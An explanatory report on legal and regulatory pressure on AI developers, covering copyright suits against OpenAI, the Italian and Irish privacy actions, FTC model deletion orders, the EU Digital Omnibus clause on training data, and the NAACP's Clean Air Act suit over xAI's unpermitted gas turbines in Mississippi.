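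Synthetic data therefore seems to work well as a supplement to human writing but poorly as a complete replacement. It doesn't remove the legal problem, since a developer has to copy an article before a model can rephrase it. A model also can't write accurate reports of events it has no information about.

Another option is text that is out of copyright or free to use. A group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI collected eight terabytes of it in 2025 and trained two small models, which performed about as well as Meta's small models from 2023. The group had far less computing power than a frontier developer, so nobody knows how good a much larger model of this kind would be. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible".

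A developer can thus do without the Times far more easily than without all copyrighted text. A court decision requiring permission for all of it would be a serious obstacle, though Chhabria expected developers to find a way to pay.

### Training in another country

A developer that lost in the United States might move its training abroad. Japan generally allows copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Singapore has a similar exception for anyone with lawful access to the material, and contracts cannot override it. Training abroad can also help a developer defend itself, as in *Getty*, where the main claim failed because Getty could not show that the training took place in Britain.

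Moving training to another country does not avoid every copyright restriction. If a model contains copies, as the Munich court decided, offering it in Germany may be illegal wherever it was trained. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting owners' refusals to allow data mining. A frontier developer would also need enough chips and electricity in the new country, which could take years to arrange. For companies that already have most of their computing power in the United States, paying for licenses would probably be easier than moving.

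They may not need to do either, because the US government supports them. On September 3, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's claim of fair use. Stein does not have to follow it, but Congress could change the law if the publishers won. Existing law also lets the government authorize its contractors to use copyrighted works on its behalf, leaving the owners to seek compensation from the government. This could protect a model built for the military, but not ChatGPT as a commercial product.

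### Has anyone asked for safer AI?

In describing the failed negotiations, The New York Times said that one of its goals was to help develop AI "in a responsible way." But it did not ask the court for safety tests, outside inspections or limits on what OpenAI could release. Like the Times, GEMA, Getty and the authors who sued Meta sought payment and control over their works.

In June 2023, some people whose data OpenAI had collected from the internet did ask for more, filing a privacy suit that sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's commercial products and an independent council to approve how those products were used. They withdrew it within months. In May 2024, Judge Chhabria dismissed a very similar suit, objecting that the complaint was full of policy grievances that federal courts could not resolve.

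Copyright law allows a judge to set terms only to prevent infringement. If the Times wins, Judge Stein could order OpenAI to filter its outputs but not to test its models for safety. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide have asked courts for age checks and parental controls. They can do so because they are suing over harm from the product, whereas the Times is suing as an unwilling supplier of training data.

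## Italy's privacy regulator against OpenAI

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there and brought it back four weeks later with several changes. The Garante later fined the company €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

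A European privacy regulator can halt a service before investigating it, whereas the writers and newspapers who sued over copyright had to wait for a judge while the developers carried on.

### What the GDPR requires of a developer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person posted it publicly, and it binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A developer that trains a model on web pages therefore processes the personal data of millions of people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer.

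Three of the GDPR's rules were central to the Italian case:

- Legal basis: a company may process personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent or a contract, and it must be able to prove that it has one.
- Transparency: a company has to explain in plain terms what it does with people's data and why.
- Breach notification: a company that exposes personal data usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

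A developer can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so it usually relies on a legal ground called *legitimate interest*. The developer must have a lawful interest, such as building a product. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests of the people concerned must also not outweigh its own. Someone who described an illness on a small forum twenty years ago has a stronger claim than a politician whose speeches appeared in the newspapers. People can also object to the processing, but the developer may continue if it has compelling reasons.

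A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ban the company from processing personal data.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued its emergency order ten days later. Besides the bug, it was concerned that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about how it used that data, and did not check users' ages.

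On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and set out what OpenAI had to do. The measures included a campaign in the Italian media, due by May 15, to tell the public how ChatGPT used personal data. ChatGPT returned on April 28, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine against OpenAI*.

By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and added an age check (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The age check was weak, since users only had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw any model, so whatever its models had already learned about Italians stayed in them.

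The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running the media campaign. If that is right, the company met the conditions for getting its Italian users back but neglected one that was due after they returned.

### The fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, decided on the fine on November 2 and announced it on December 20. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, lists its five charges:

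1. OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach.
2. It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started.
3. Its privacy policy told people too little.
4. It had no system for checking users' ages.
5. It did not carry out the campaign of 2023.

Besides the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content the regulator would approve in advance.

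OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questions the amount, because the face recognition company Clearview AI had been fined €20 million for what many people consider much worse conduct. But the GDPR bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue. News reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, so the fine equaled roughly a day and a half of revenue.

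OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. On March 21, 2025, the court suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May.

### How an Irish office ended the Italian case

Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with its lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and regulators in other countries can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, settles the dispute. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it.

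OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition and decided on the fine nearly nine months after it.

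The court reasoned as follows:

1. ChatGPT affected people in many EU countries, so the one-stop-shop rule applied once OpenAI had an establishment.
2. The GDPR does not spell out what happens if a company acquires its first establishment during a case. The EDPB addressed this in a 2019 opinion, which is not binding law but which the court treated as authoritative. Under the opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision.
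3. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but it had not made a final decision by February 15, so it should have sent the case to Ireland.

The Garante replied that the rule covered only continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished. The judge, Damiana Colla, noted the EDPB's statement that such cases "mainly" involve continuing breaches, which implies that some do not. She also objected that a court would have to examine how long each breach lasted, a question about the merits, before it knew which regulator could hear the case.

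A national regulator can still act on purely local cases and on cases that the lead authority declines, and it can take urgent temporary measures. The court found that none of these exceptions applied. It annulled the whole decision and ended OpenAI's guarantee. It did not examine the other nine grounds of appeal, which included the legal basis for training and the size of the fine.

### Who can judge the launch now?

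*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an article by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the unresolved charges. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) questions whether it can. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, and some of the alleged violations ended before that establishment existed. For example, OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting the data breach passed before it had incorporated the Irish company. The court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it, so no regulator may be able to punish what OpenAI did at the launch.

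Christakis and Monga also describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment, could take advantage of the ruling. About a dozen European regulators are investigating the company. If it opened an EU office and had it recognized a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and all the other pending cases would fall.

Their objection is convincing for a single past event such as the missed notification. It is weaker for training, because OpenAI has kept training models since 2024 and Ireland can examine what it does now. The court also did not find that OpenAI set up the Irish company to escape the Garante. European regulators had wanted OpenAI to have a presence in the EU, and the Cross-Border Data Forum article describes the Irish establishment as one result of their pressure.

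A single judge issued the judgment at first instance. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione.

### Ireland's dealings with X and Meta

Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the country's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the most important privacy regulator for AI. In 2024 it got two developers to change their plans without fining either.

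X, the social network, had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the country's High Court for an urgent order to stop this. No lead EU data protection authority had used this power against an AI system before. Within days X agreed to suspend using posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made the commitment permanent. Grok stayed available in Europe, and xAI could still train it on posts from the rest of the world.

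Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training. In December, the board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training but left regulators to judge each case. Meanwhile, Meta wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to its models' output.

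A German consumer organization, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. On May 23, 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to block the training, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court gave weight to the posts being public and to users' ability to object. Meta started training a few days later.

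| Action | Pressure on the developer | What the developer changed | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Loss of the Italian market | Privacy notice, objections to training, age check | The same models |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, 2024 | €15 million and a media campaign | Nothing known | Everything |
| Ireland's court application against X, 2024 | A possible court order | Gave up three months of European posts | Grok, with other data |
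| Ireland's talks with Meta, 2024–25 | A possible investigation or ban | An 11-month pause, better notices and filters | Training, after the pause |

X gave up data for good, while Meta only postponed using its data and made that use less intrusive. The delay was long enough to affect a training cycle, but it probably did not hold back Meta's models much, because Meta could still train on posts from other continents.

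The DPC has been slower to reach formal decisions. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' posts, and in February 2026 it opened another into sexualized images that Grok had made of real people. Other national regulators sent their files on OpenAI to the DPC after February 2024. As of June 2026, by PPC Land's count, the annulled Italian decision was the only final GDPR sanction against a major AI provider.

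The DPC does fine large companies over other matters. PPC Land (2026) reports that the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 for sending data abroad. The privacy group noyb complains that Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of its fines on major companies. The figure is low partly because billions of euros in fines are still under appeal, but a developer can reasonably expect years to pass before it has to pay.

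### Model deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than any European regulator by making companies destroy models. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general law against unfair and deceptive practices, but it can order deletion so that the company does not keep what it gained.

A deletion order normally begins with an investigation and a draft complaint. The company then negotiates a settlement, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The final order sets deadlines for deleting first the data and then any models or algorithms developed with them. The company must confirm the deletions in writing and risks large penalties if it later breaks the order.

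In *Everalbum* (2021), the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public data to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The order gave it 90 days to delete the models it had built with users' photos. By then the company, renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of those photos.

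*WW and Kurbo* (2022) concerned Kurbo, a diet app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents or getting the parents' consent. Hundreds of users had signed up as teenagers and later changed their birth dates to make themselves younger, yet they kept their accounts. WW paid a $1.5 million fine, which the law on children's privacy allows, and had to delete the children's data and any algorithms derived from it.

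The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed or accused innocent customers. In *Rite Aid* (2023), the FTC banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

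No known FTC deletion order has concerned a frontier model. The agency was investigating OpenAI by July 2023, partly over its handling of personal data, but no public order has followed.

There are good reasons to expect this to continue. Everalbum's models had one purpose and depended heavily on photos the company had no right to use in that way. A frontier model learns from trillions of words and has many lawful uses, and those uses are also the main obstacle to having one destroyed under copyright law. The United States also has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so collecting public text is not in itself a violation. A developer would be in more danger if it promised not to train on its customers' conversations and then trained on them.

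The FTC's priorities also depend on the administration. In December 2025 it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, in response to President Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI. In Europe, the EDPB's 2024 opinion says that regulators may order a company to erase a model if milder measures are not enough, but none has done this to a frontier developer.

### The fight over a clause on AI training

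In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question of legal basis by changing the GDPR. Its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would add an Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In return, people would get more information and an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than their existing right.

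EU laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council at first rejected the clause, in a draft of April 15, 2026 that Agence Europe covered under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council's May 21 draft included much of the clause's wording, but only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that developers had lost the clear legal basis the Commission offered them, and that the public had lost the unconditional right to object.

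The clause's removal was not definitive. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September the clause was back in a leaked text as Article 88bis, according to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a protest by Europe's teaching unions. The Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position on October 21. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

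Some opponents were not defending privacy. Estonia, with Bulgaria and Latvia, argued that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology. Germany wanted to loosen the law further and had proposed exempting some companies altogether, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

The critics and other readers disagree about how much the clause would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads the clause as keeping the existing balancing test. Sensitive information, such as health data, could remain in training data only if a company had collected it incidentally. The company would have to delete any it found or, if this was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

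Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, because legitimate interest has always included a balancing test. But noyb is right that the safeguards are mostly duties companies already have. Developers regained their legal basis without the public getting more than the ordinary right to object.

There is a similar dispute about who would benefit. Aura Salla, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. noyb replies that American companies already hold most of the data and have the money to exploit it.

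The clause is not yet law. Salla has more than 1,500 amendments to work through with the other lead negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, who opposes weakening data protection. The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission only after that. If the clause passes, a developer would still have to choose its legal basis before it starts training, which the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to do.

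### Why the ban moved OpenAI more than the fine

The Cross-Border Data Forum article concludes that the 2023 ban had a considerable effect even though the fine did not last. The timing supports this conclusion, since OpenAI changed its service within four weeks of the ban. The fine came 19 months later and led to no known change.

The comparison is slightly biased against fines. The ban came first, when OpenAI still had easy improvements to make, and the fine punished past conduct. OpenAI also did not have to pay while its appeal was pending. A much larger fine that survived appeal might have had more effect.

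A ban still gives a company a reason to comply that a larger fine would not, because the company loses business every day until it complies. It would owe the fine for its past conduct however well it behaved afterwards.

OpenAI probably acted quickly more because it worried that other countries would follow Italy than because it was losing Italian revenue. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations that spring, and the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT. A ban across the EU would have shut the company out of a market of about 450 million people. Lost Italian revenue can hardly explain the speed. If the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times OpenAI's revenue in Italy, that revenue was not much more than €750,000 for the whole period, and losing four weeks of it would have been trivial.

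A ban does not always make a developer comply. In January 2025 the Garante restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). They did not cooperate, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek had less to lose in Italy than OpenAI, and anyone there could still download its models and run them without the company's app.

Privacy regulators thus have some strengths that copyright owners lack. They can single out one developer, act within days and let the service return once the developer meets stated conditions. The Garante set such conditions in April 2023. But regulators can withhold only access to users and to some of those users' data, and a developer can easily replace one region's posts with another's.

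Courts and legislatures can also take these powers away. Now that OpenAI has an Irish establishment, Italy could ban ChatGPT again only as an urgent measure, for up to three months, and Ireland would normally make any lasting decision. If the Omnibus clause passes, regulators will find it harder to argue that training has no legal basis.

The Garante's conditions have to concern personal data. It could demand an age check because the GDPR gives children's data special protection. It could not have made ChatGPT's return depend on a test of whether the model helps people build weapons.

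## The NAACP against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, the oldest and largest U.S. civil rights organization, sued xAI for running a field of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits. The turbines power a data center a mile away in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk founded xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. The Justice Department asked the court to end the suit, arguing that the military needs xAI's chatbot, Grok. In October a federal judge ruled that the government could join the case but not end it.

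### Power without waiting for the grid

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and a utility may need years to connect it. xAI avoided the wait by generating power with natural gas turbines on trailers.

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, was the first site where xAI started gas turbines before applying for air permits. xAI leased the site in March 2024 and by August had 16 turbines there, with a capacity of about 105 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint. By the end of March 2025 it had 35 turbines with a capacity of 421 megawatts. The site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood, and local groups held public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters and comments against the turbines.

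xAI removed some of them after the NAACP's lawyers threatened to sue in June 2025, and the county health department then issued a permit for 15. The threat probably wasn't the only reason for the removals, because grid power was reaching the site at around the same time. The permit limits the site's turbines to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

The second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, so a Mississippi agency decided which permits they needed. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, acquired the land in July 2025. The first three turbines were there on August 1, and by November 18 turbines were powering the data center. By the end of the year there were 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, enough to power roughly 350,000 H100s.

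### The permits xAI did not have

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollution in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP accuses xAI of breaking three sets of requirements.

| Requirement | When it applies | The 27 turbines, as the NAACP describes them |
|---|---|---|
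| State construction and operating permits | Any new stationary source of certain pollutants, unless the state's plan exempts it | A stationary source with no exemption |
| Federal permit for major sources | 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides | About 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 580 tons of carbon monoxide |
| Standards for hazardous pollutants | 10 tons or more a year of any one of them | About 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer |

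These tonnages are the turbines' potential emissions in a year. Permit requirements depend on potential emissions, but actual emissions may be lower.

Before building a major source of pollution, a company must show by computer modeling that the source will not push pollution above the federal limits, and the public must have a chance to comment. The company must also use the best available pollution controls. For turbines, these can include selective catalytic reduction, in which a catalyst turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Only xAI's 14 smallest turbines had this equipment. The larger ones injected water to reduce emissions, and the NAACP estimates that better controls could cut their nitrogen oxides by another 90 percent.

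xAI did not apply for permits for these turbines because it believed they were exempt, and Mississippi agreed. In July 2025 Brent Mayo, a vice president of xAI, emailed the state's environmental regulator about the plan. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines were exempt, for two reasons. Each would stay on a trailer, which made it "mobile," and each would be on the site for less than 12 months, which made it "temporary."

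The NAACP answers that Mississippi's plan has no exemption for temporary equipment, and that "mobile sources" are cars, trains and other machines that pollute while moving. Under federal standards, a turbine is stationary if it does not move while working, even if mounted on a vehicle. In January 2026 the EPA confirmed that large turbines like xAI's need permits, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* by Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that represents the NAACP in the case.

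The NAACP has the better argument, because putting the turbines on trailers makes them easier to deliver but doesn't make them similar to trucks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs describe each turbine as 100 feet long and weighing more than 200,000 pounds. xAI also laid concrete pads to support them.

### A permit for different turbines

While the first turbines were running, xAI applied through MZX Tech on August 22, 2025, to build a permanent plant on the same land. Mississippi issued the permit on March 11, 2026. It covers 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts and limits them to about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permit did not cover any of the 27 turbines already there because they are different models.

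Pollution controls can greatly reduce turbine emissions. The permit allows the permanent plant to emit about 0.35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt of capacity, while the 27 unpermitted turbines could emit about 3.5 tons, ten times as much.

The state approved the permanent plant in less than seven months, and in emails to each other, officials described a "rush" to finish. But seven months is about as long as a training cycle. By starting with unpermitted turbines, xAI had electricity for its Colossus 2 data center months before it could lawfully have begun building the permanent plant.

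xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP gave formal notice on February 13, 2026, that it would sue. It installed six more after March 3, bringing the total to 33 by the day of the suit, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). By mid-May there were 57, according to a WIRED report cited by Gizmodo.

The NAACP calculated that the 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged total for the larger fleet at more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde.

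### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators do not. A *citizen suit* usually proceeds as follows:

1. The citizens notify the EPA, the state and the polluter, then wait 60 days. They can skip the wait if they are suing over a major source built without a permit.
2. If the EPA or the state sues the polluter during that time and pursues the case diligently, the citizens generally cannot bring their own.
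3. In court, the citizens have to show that the pollution affects them. The NAACP described several members, including a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise.
4. If they win, the judge can order the polluter to comply and to pay civil penalties. The penalties go to the US Treasury, so the citizens do not profit from them.

Neither the EPA nor Mississippi took action, and the NAACP sued exactly 60 days after its notice. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. To get one, the NAACP has to meet conditions similar to those the Times would face for a permanent injunction, and also show that it will probably win the case. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24.

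### The military's need for Grok

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Clean Air Act allows the government to join any citizen suit. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department argued mainly that this includes a right to end the suit, because the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law. It added that the court had no authority to judge its reasons.

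Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on the military's secret and top-secret networks. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Grok helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley warned that a shortage of electricity or computing capacity would severely affect many of the military's tools.

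xAI went further in October, telling an appeals court that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the NAACP got its injunction, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with another statement in the same brief, that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If xAI has computing capacity to spare for competitors' models, it could probably give the military's work priority after losing some turbines. Breaking contracts with those competitors might be expensive, but that is a commercial problem. The military also has two other models for its classified networks, by Stanley's own count.

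The legal argument is stronger. Prosecutors can normally drop a case, and a private group does not have to consider military operations when it decides whom to sue. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's fraud suit over the whistleblower's objection. But the fraud statute expressly allows such dismissals, and the Clean Air Act does not. The Act lets the government block a citizen suit by suing the polluter first, but the Justice Department had chosen not to enforce the Act and wanted to stop others from enforcing it.

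The NAACP's lawyers object that if courts accepted the Trump administration's argument, any administration could protect any polluter it favored from citizen suits (Earthjustice, *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*).

The Clean Air Act has a narrow national security exemption. The president can exempt a plant from the standards for hazardous pollutants for up to two years at a time if national security requires it and the technology to comply is not available. The exemption would not cover the missing construction permits. It would also be hard to claim that the technology is unavailable, since xAI's smaller turbines already had catalysts of the kind that reduce formaldehyde.

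In July the Justice Department told the court that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). Yet six months earlier, according to Earthjustice, the EPA had confirmed that turbines like these need permits.

### Judge Brown's rulings

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the government's motion by September 18. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case.

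On October 19 Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could join the suit but could not dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. She also considered the appeal premature. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that its turbines were mobile and that citizen suits violate the Constitution. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown held that the turbines were not mobile sources and that Mississippi's opinion did not bind a federal court. She also rejected the constitutional argument, writing that citizens sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are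 not exercising the federal government's executive power."

Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. But xAI has lost its main explanation for not having permits, so it will probably struggle to win on that question.

The request for an injunction has moved more slowly. The August hearing was delayed, and in October xAI's lawyers still described a hearing as "looming." In late November, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, Earthjustice's page on the case, still listed the October 30 ruling as the latest development and mentioned no injunction. The government has so far failed to end the case, but xAI has gained more than six months to use the turbines and prepare their replacements.

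### The case for xAI and Mississippi

xAI's best point is that it asked the regulator and followed the answer. Brown agreed that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position. It would be harsh to impose the maximum penalty on a company for relying on written advice from the agency in charge. However, this is a reason for a smaller penalty, and it does not justify running the turbines without permits from now on. xAI had also proposed the exemption itself, since Mayo's email had already told the regulator that the turbines were "allowed."

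xAI also says that monitoring and expert modeling show no violations of federal air standards caused by the turbines. The federal government classifies the area as meeting its standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP replies that monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, where Southaven is, have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years. The classification and the readings can both be correct, because an area's classification does not change automatically when its readings rise. The permit process is meant to settle such disagreements before a plant starts operating, but xAI ran the turbines without first going through it.

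xAI describes the turbines as "truly temporary." A state order sets a date for retiring each one, and xAI had removed nearly a dozen by October 2026. In July the company said that removing them all would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). But according to the NAACP's dates, xAI had 18 turbines in place by the end of August 2025. If so, several had stayed longer than the 12 months on which Mississippi based its exemption.

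Mississippi's interest is largely economic. Governor Tate Reeves asked the court to protect the state's interests and cited about $20 billion of investment by xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The state also objects that the suit upsets how federal and state regulators divide their work. Mississippi can reasonably claim the right to make most permit decisions without interference. But Congress required state plans to meet federal standards partly because pollution crosses borders, and the people breathing this pollution include Tennessee residents, who can't vote in Mississippi.

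### What xAI might have to pay

The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation, and the total depends on how the court counts violations. The table compares a year of penalties with the $20 billion investment.

| Violations counted per day | Penalty for one year | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One, for the whole plant | $45 million | 0.2% |
| Three, one for each legal claim | $136 million | 0.7% |
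| 27, one for each turbine | $1.2 billion | 6% |

The complaint most clearly supports the first way of counting violations. It treats the 27 turbines as a single plant, and the NAACP seeks the maximum daily penalty under each of its three claims. The closing request is for that amount "per day per violation," so a court might multiply it by three. The NAACP does not request a separate penalty for each turbine.

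All three figures are maximums. Judges can reduce a penalty if the company acted in good faith, and they consider how much it gained by breaking the law. That gain could be large, because Anthropic's rent alone brings SpaceX about $41 million a day. A full year of penalties at the single count would cost SpaceX only slightly more than one day's rent.

Even $1.2 billion a year might not have deterred a company that was spending $20 billion and wanted to start months earlier. An injunction would be much more serious because, without the turbines or a replacement, hundreds of thousands of chips could stand idle, and xAI could not fix that by paying.

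### Pressure on a landlord

The NAACP sued xAI, which runs the turbines, but other developers, including Anthropic and Google, depend on xAI for computing capacity. According to news reports, Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 1, the first Memphis site, which gets no power from the Southaven turbines. xAI's brief suggests that Claude also relies on the Southaven facilities but does not explain how. An injunction against xAI could therefore also disrupt Anthropic and Google, although the NAACP has no complaint against either.

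Someone who wanted to use a citizen suit to put pressure on Anthropic would have to sue SpaceX, and Anthropic could respond by renting elsewhere. Most of the harm would fall on xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Air permits work better for putting pressure on a developer that generates its own power.

xAI's turbines were a good substitute for the grid, because they supplied hundreds of megawatts within months. But they also gave the company's neighbors a legal power they would not have had over a data center that simply bought electricity. A household in Southaven cannot tell a utility whom to serve, but it can sue the owner of an unpermitted power plant nearby.

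That power has been slow to take effect. In the almost ten months since the NAACP's first notice, xAI has had time to train and release new models. The removals at Southaven do not clearly show that the suit worked, because xAI was already planning a permanent plant before the NAACP gave notice. Pressure may have had more effect at the first site, where a permit with a strict limit followed the threat to sue, but xAI then took the same approach in Mississippi.

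An air permit makes running a plant conditional on controlling its emissions, which regulators can check by measuring what comes out of the stacks. A court could order xAI to meet such conditions at Southaven, but the Clean Air Act would not let the court ask how xAI tests Grok.

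## New York's pause on large data centers and the local bans

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to pause permits for large data centers. Many towns and counties have adopted their own pauses or bans, and voters favored tighter control in 46 of 47 local ballots in 2026. Opponents have stopped some projects and delayed many more, but they are not known to have delayed the training of a frontier model.

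Most data centers take their power from the grid, so their neighbors cannot sue over unpermitted turbines as the NAACP did in Southaven. Instead, they turn to the officials who must approve the projects.

### The approvals a large data center needs

| What the builder needs | Who can refuse or delay it | A common way around |
|---|---|---|
| Land with the right zoning | The town, city or county, and sometimes its voters | Another town, or a lawsuit |
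| A grid connection | The utility and the regional grid operator, under a state commission | On-site generation |
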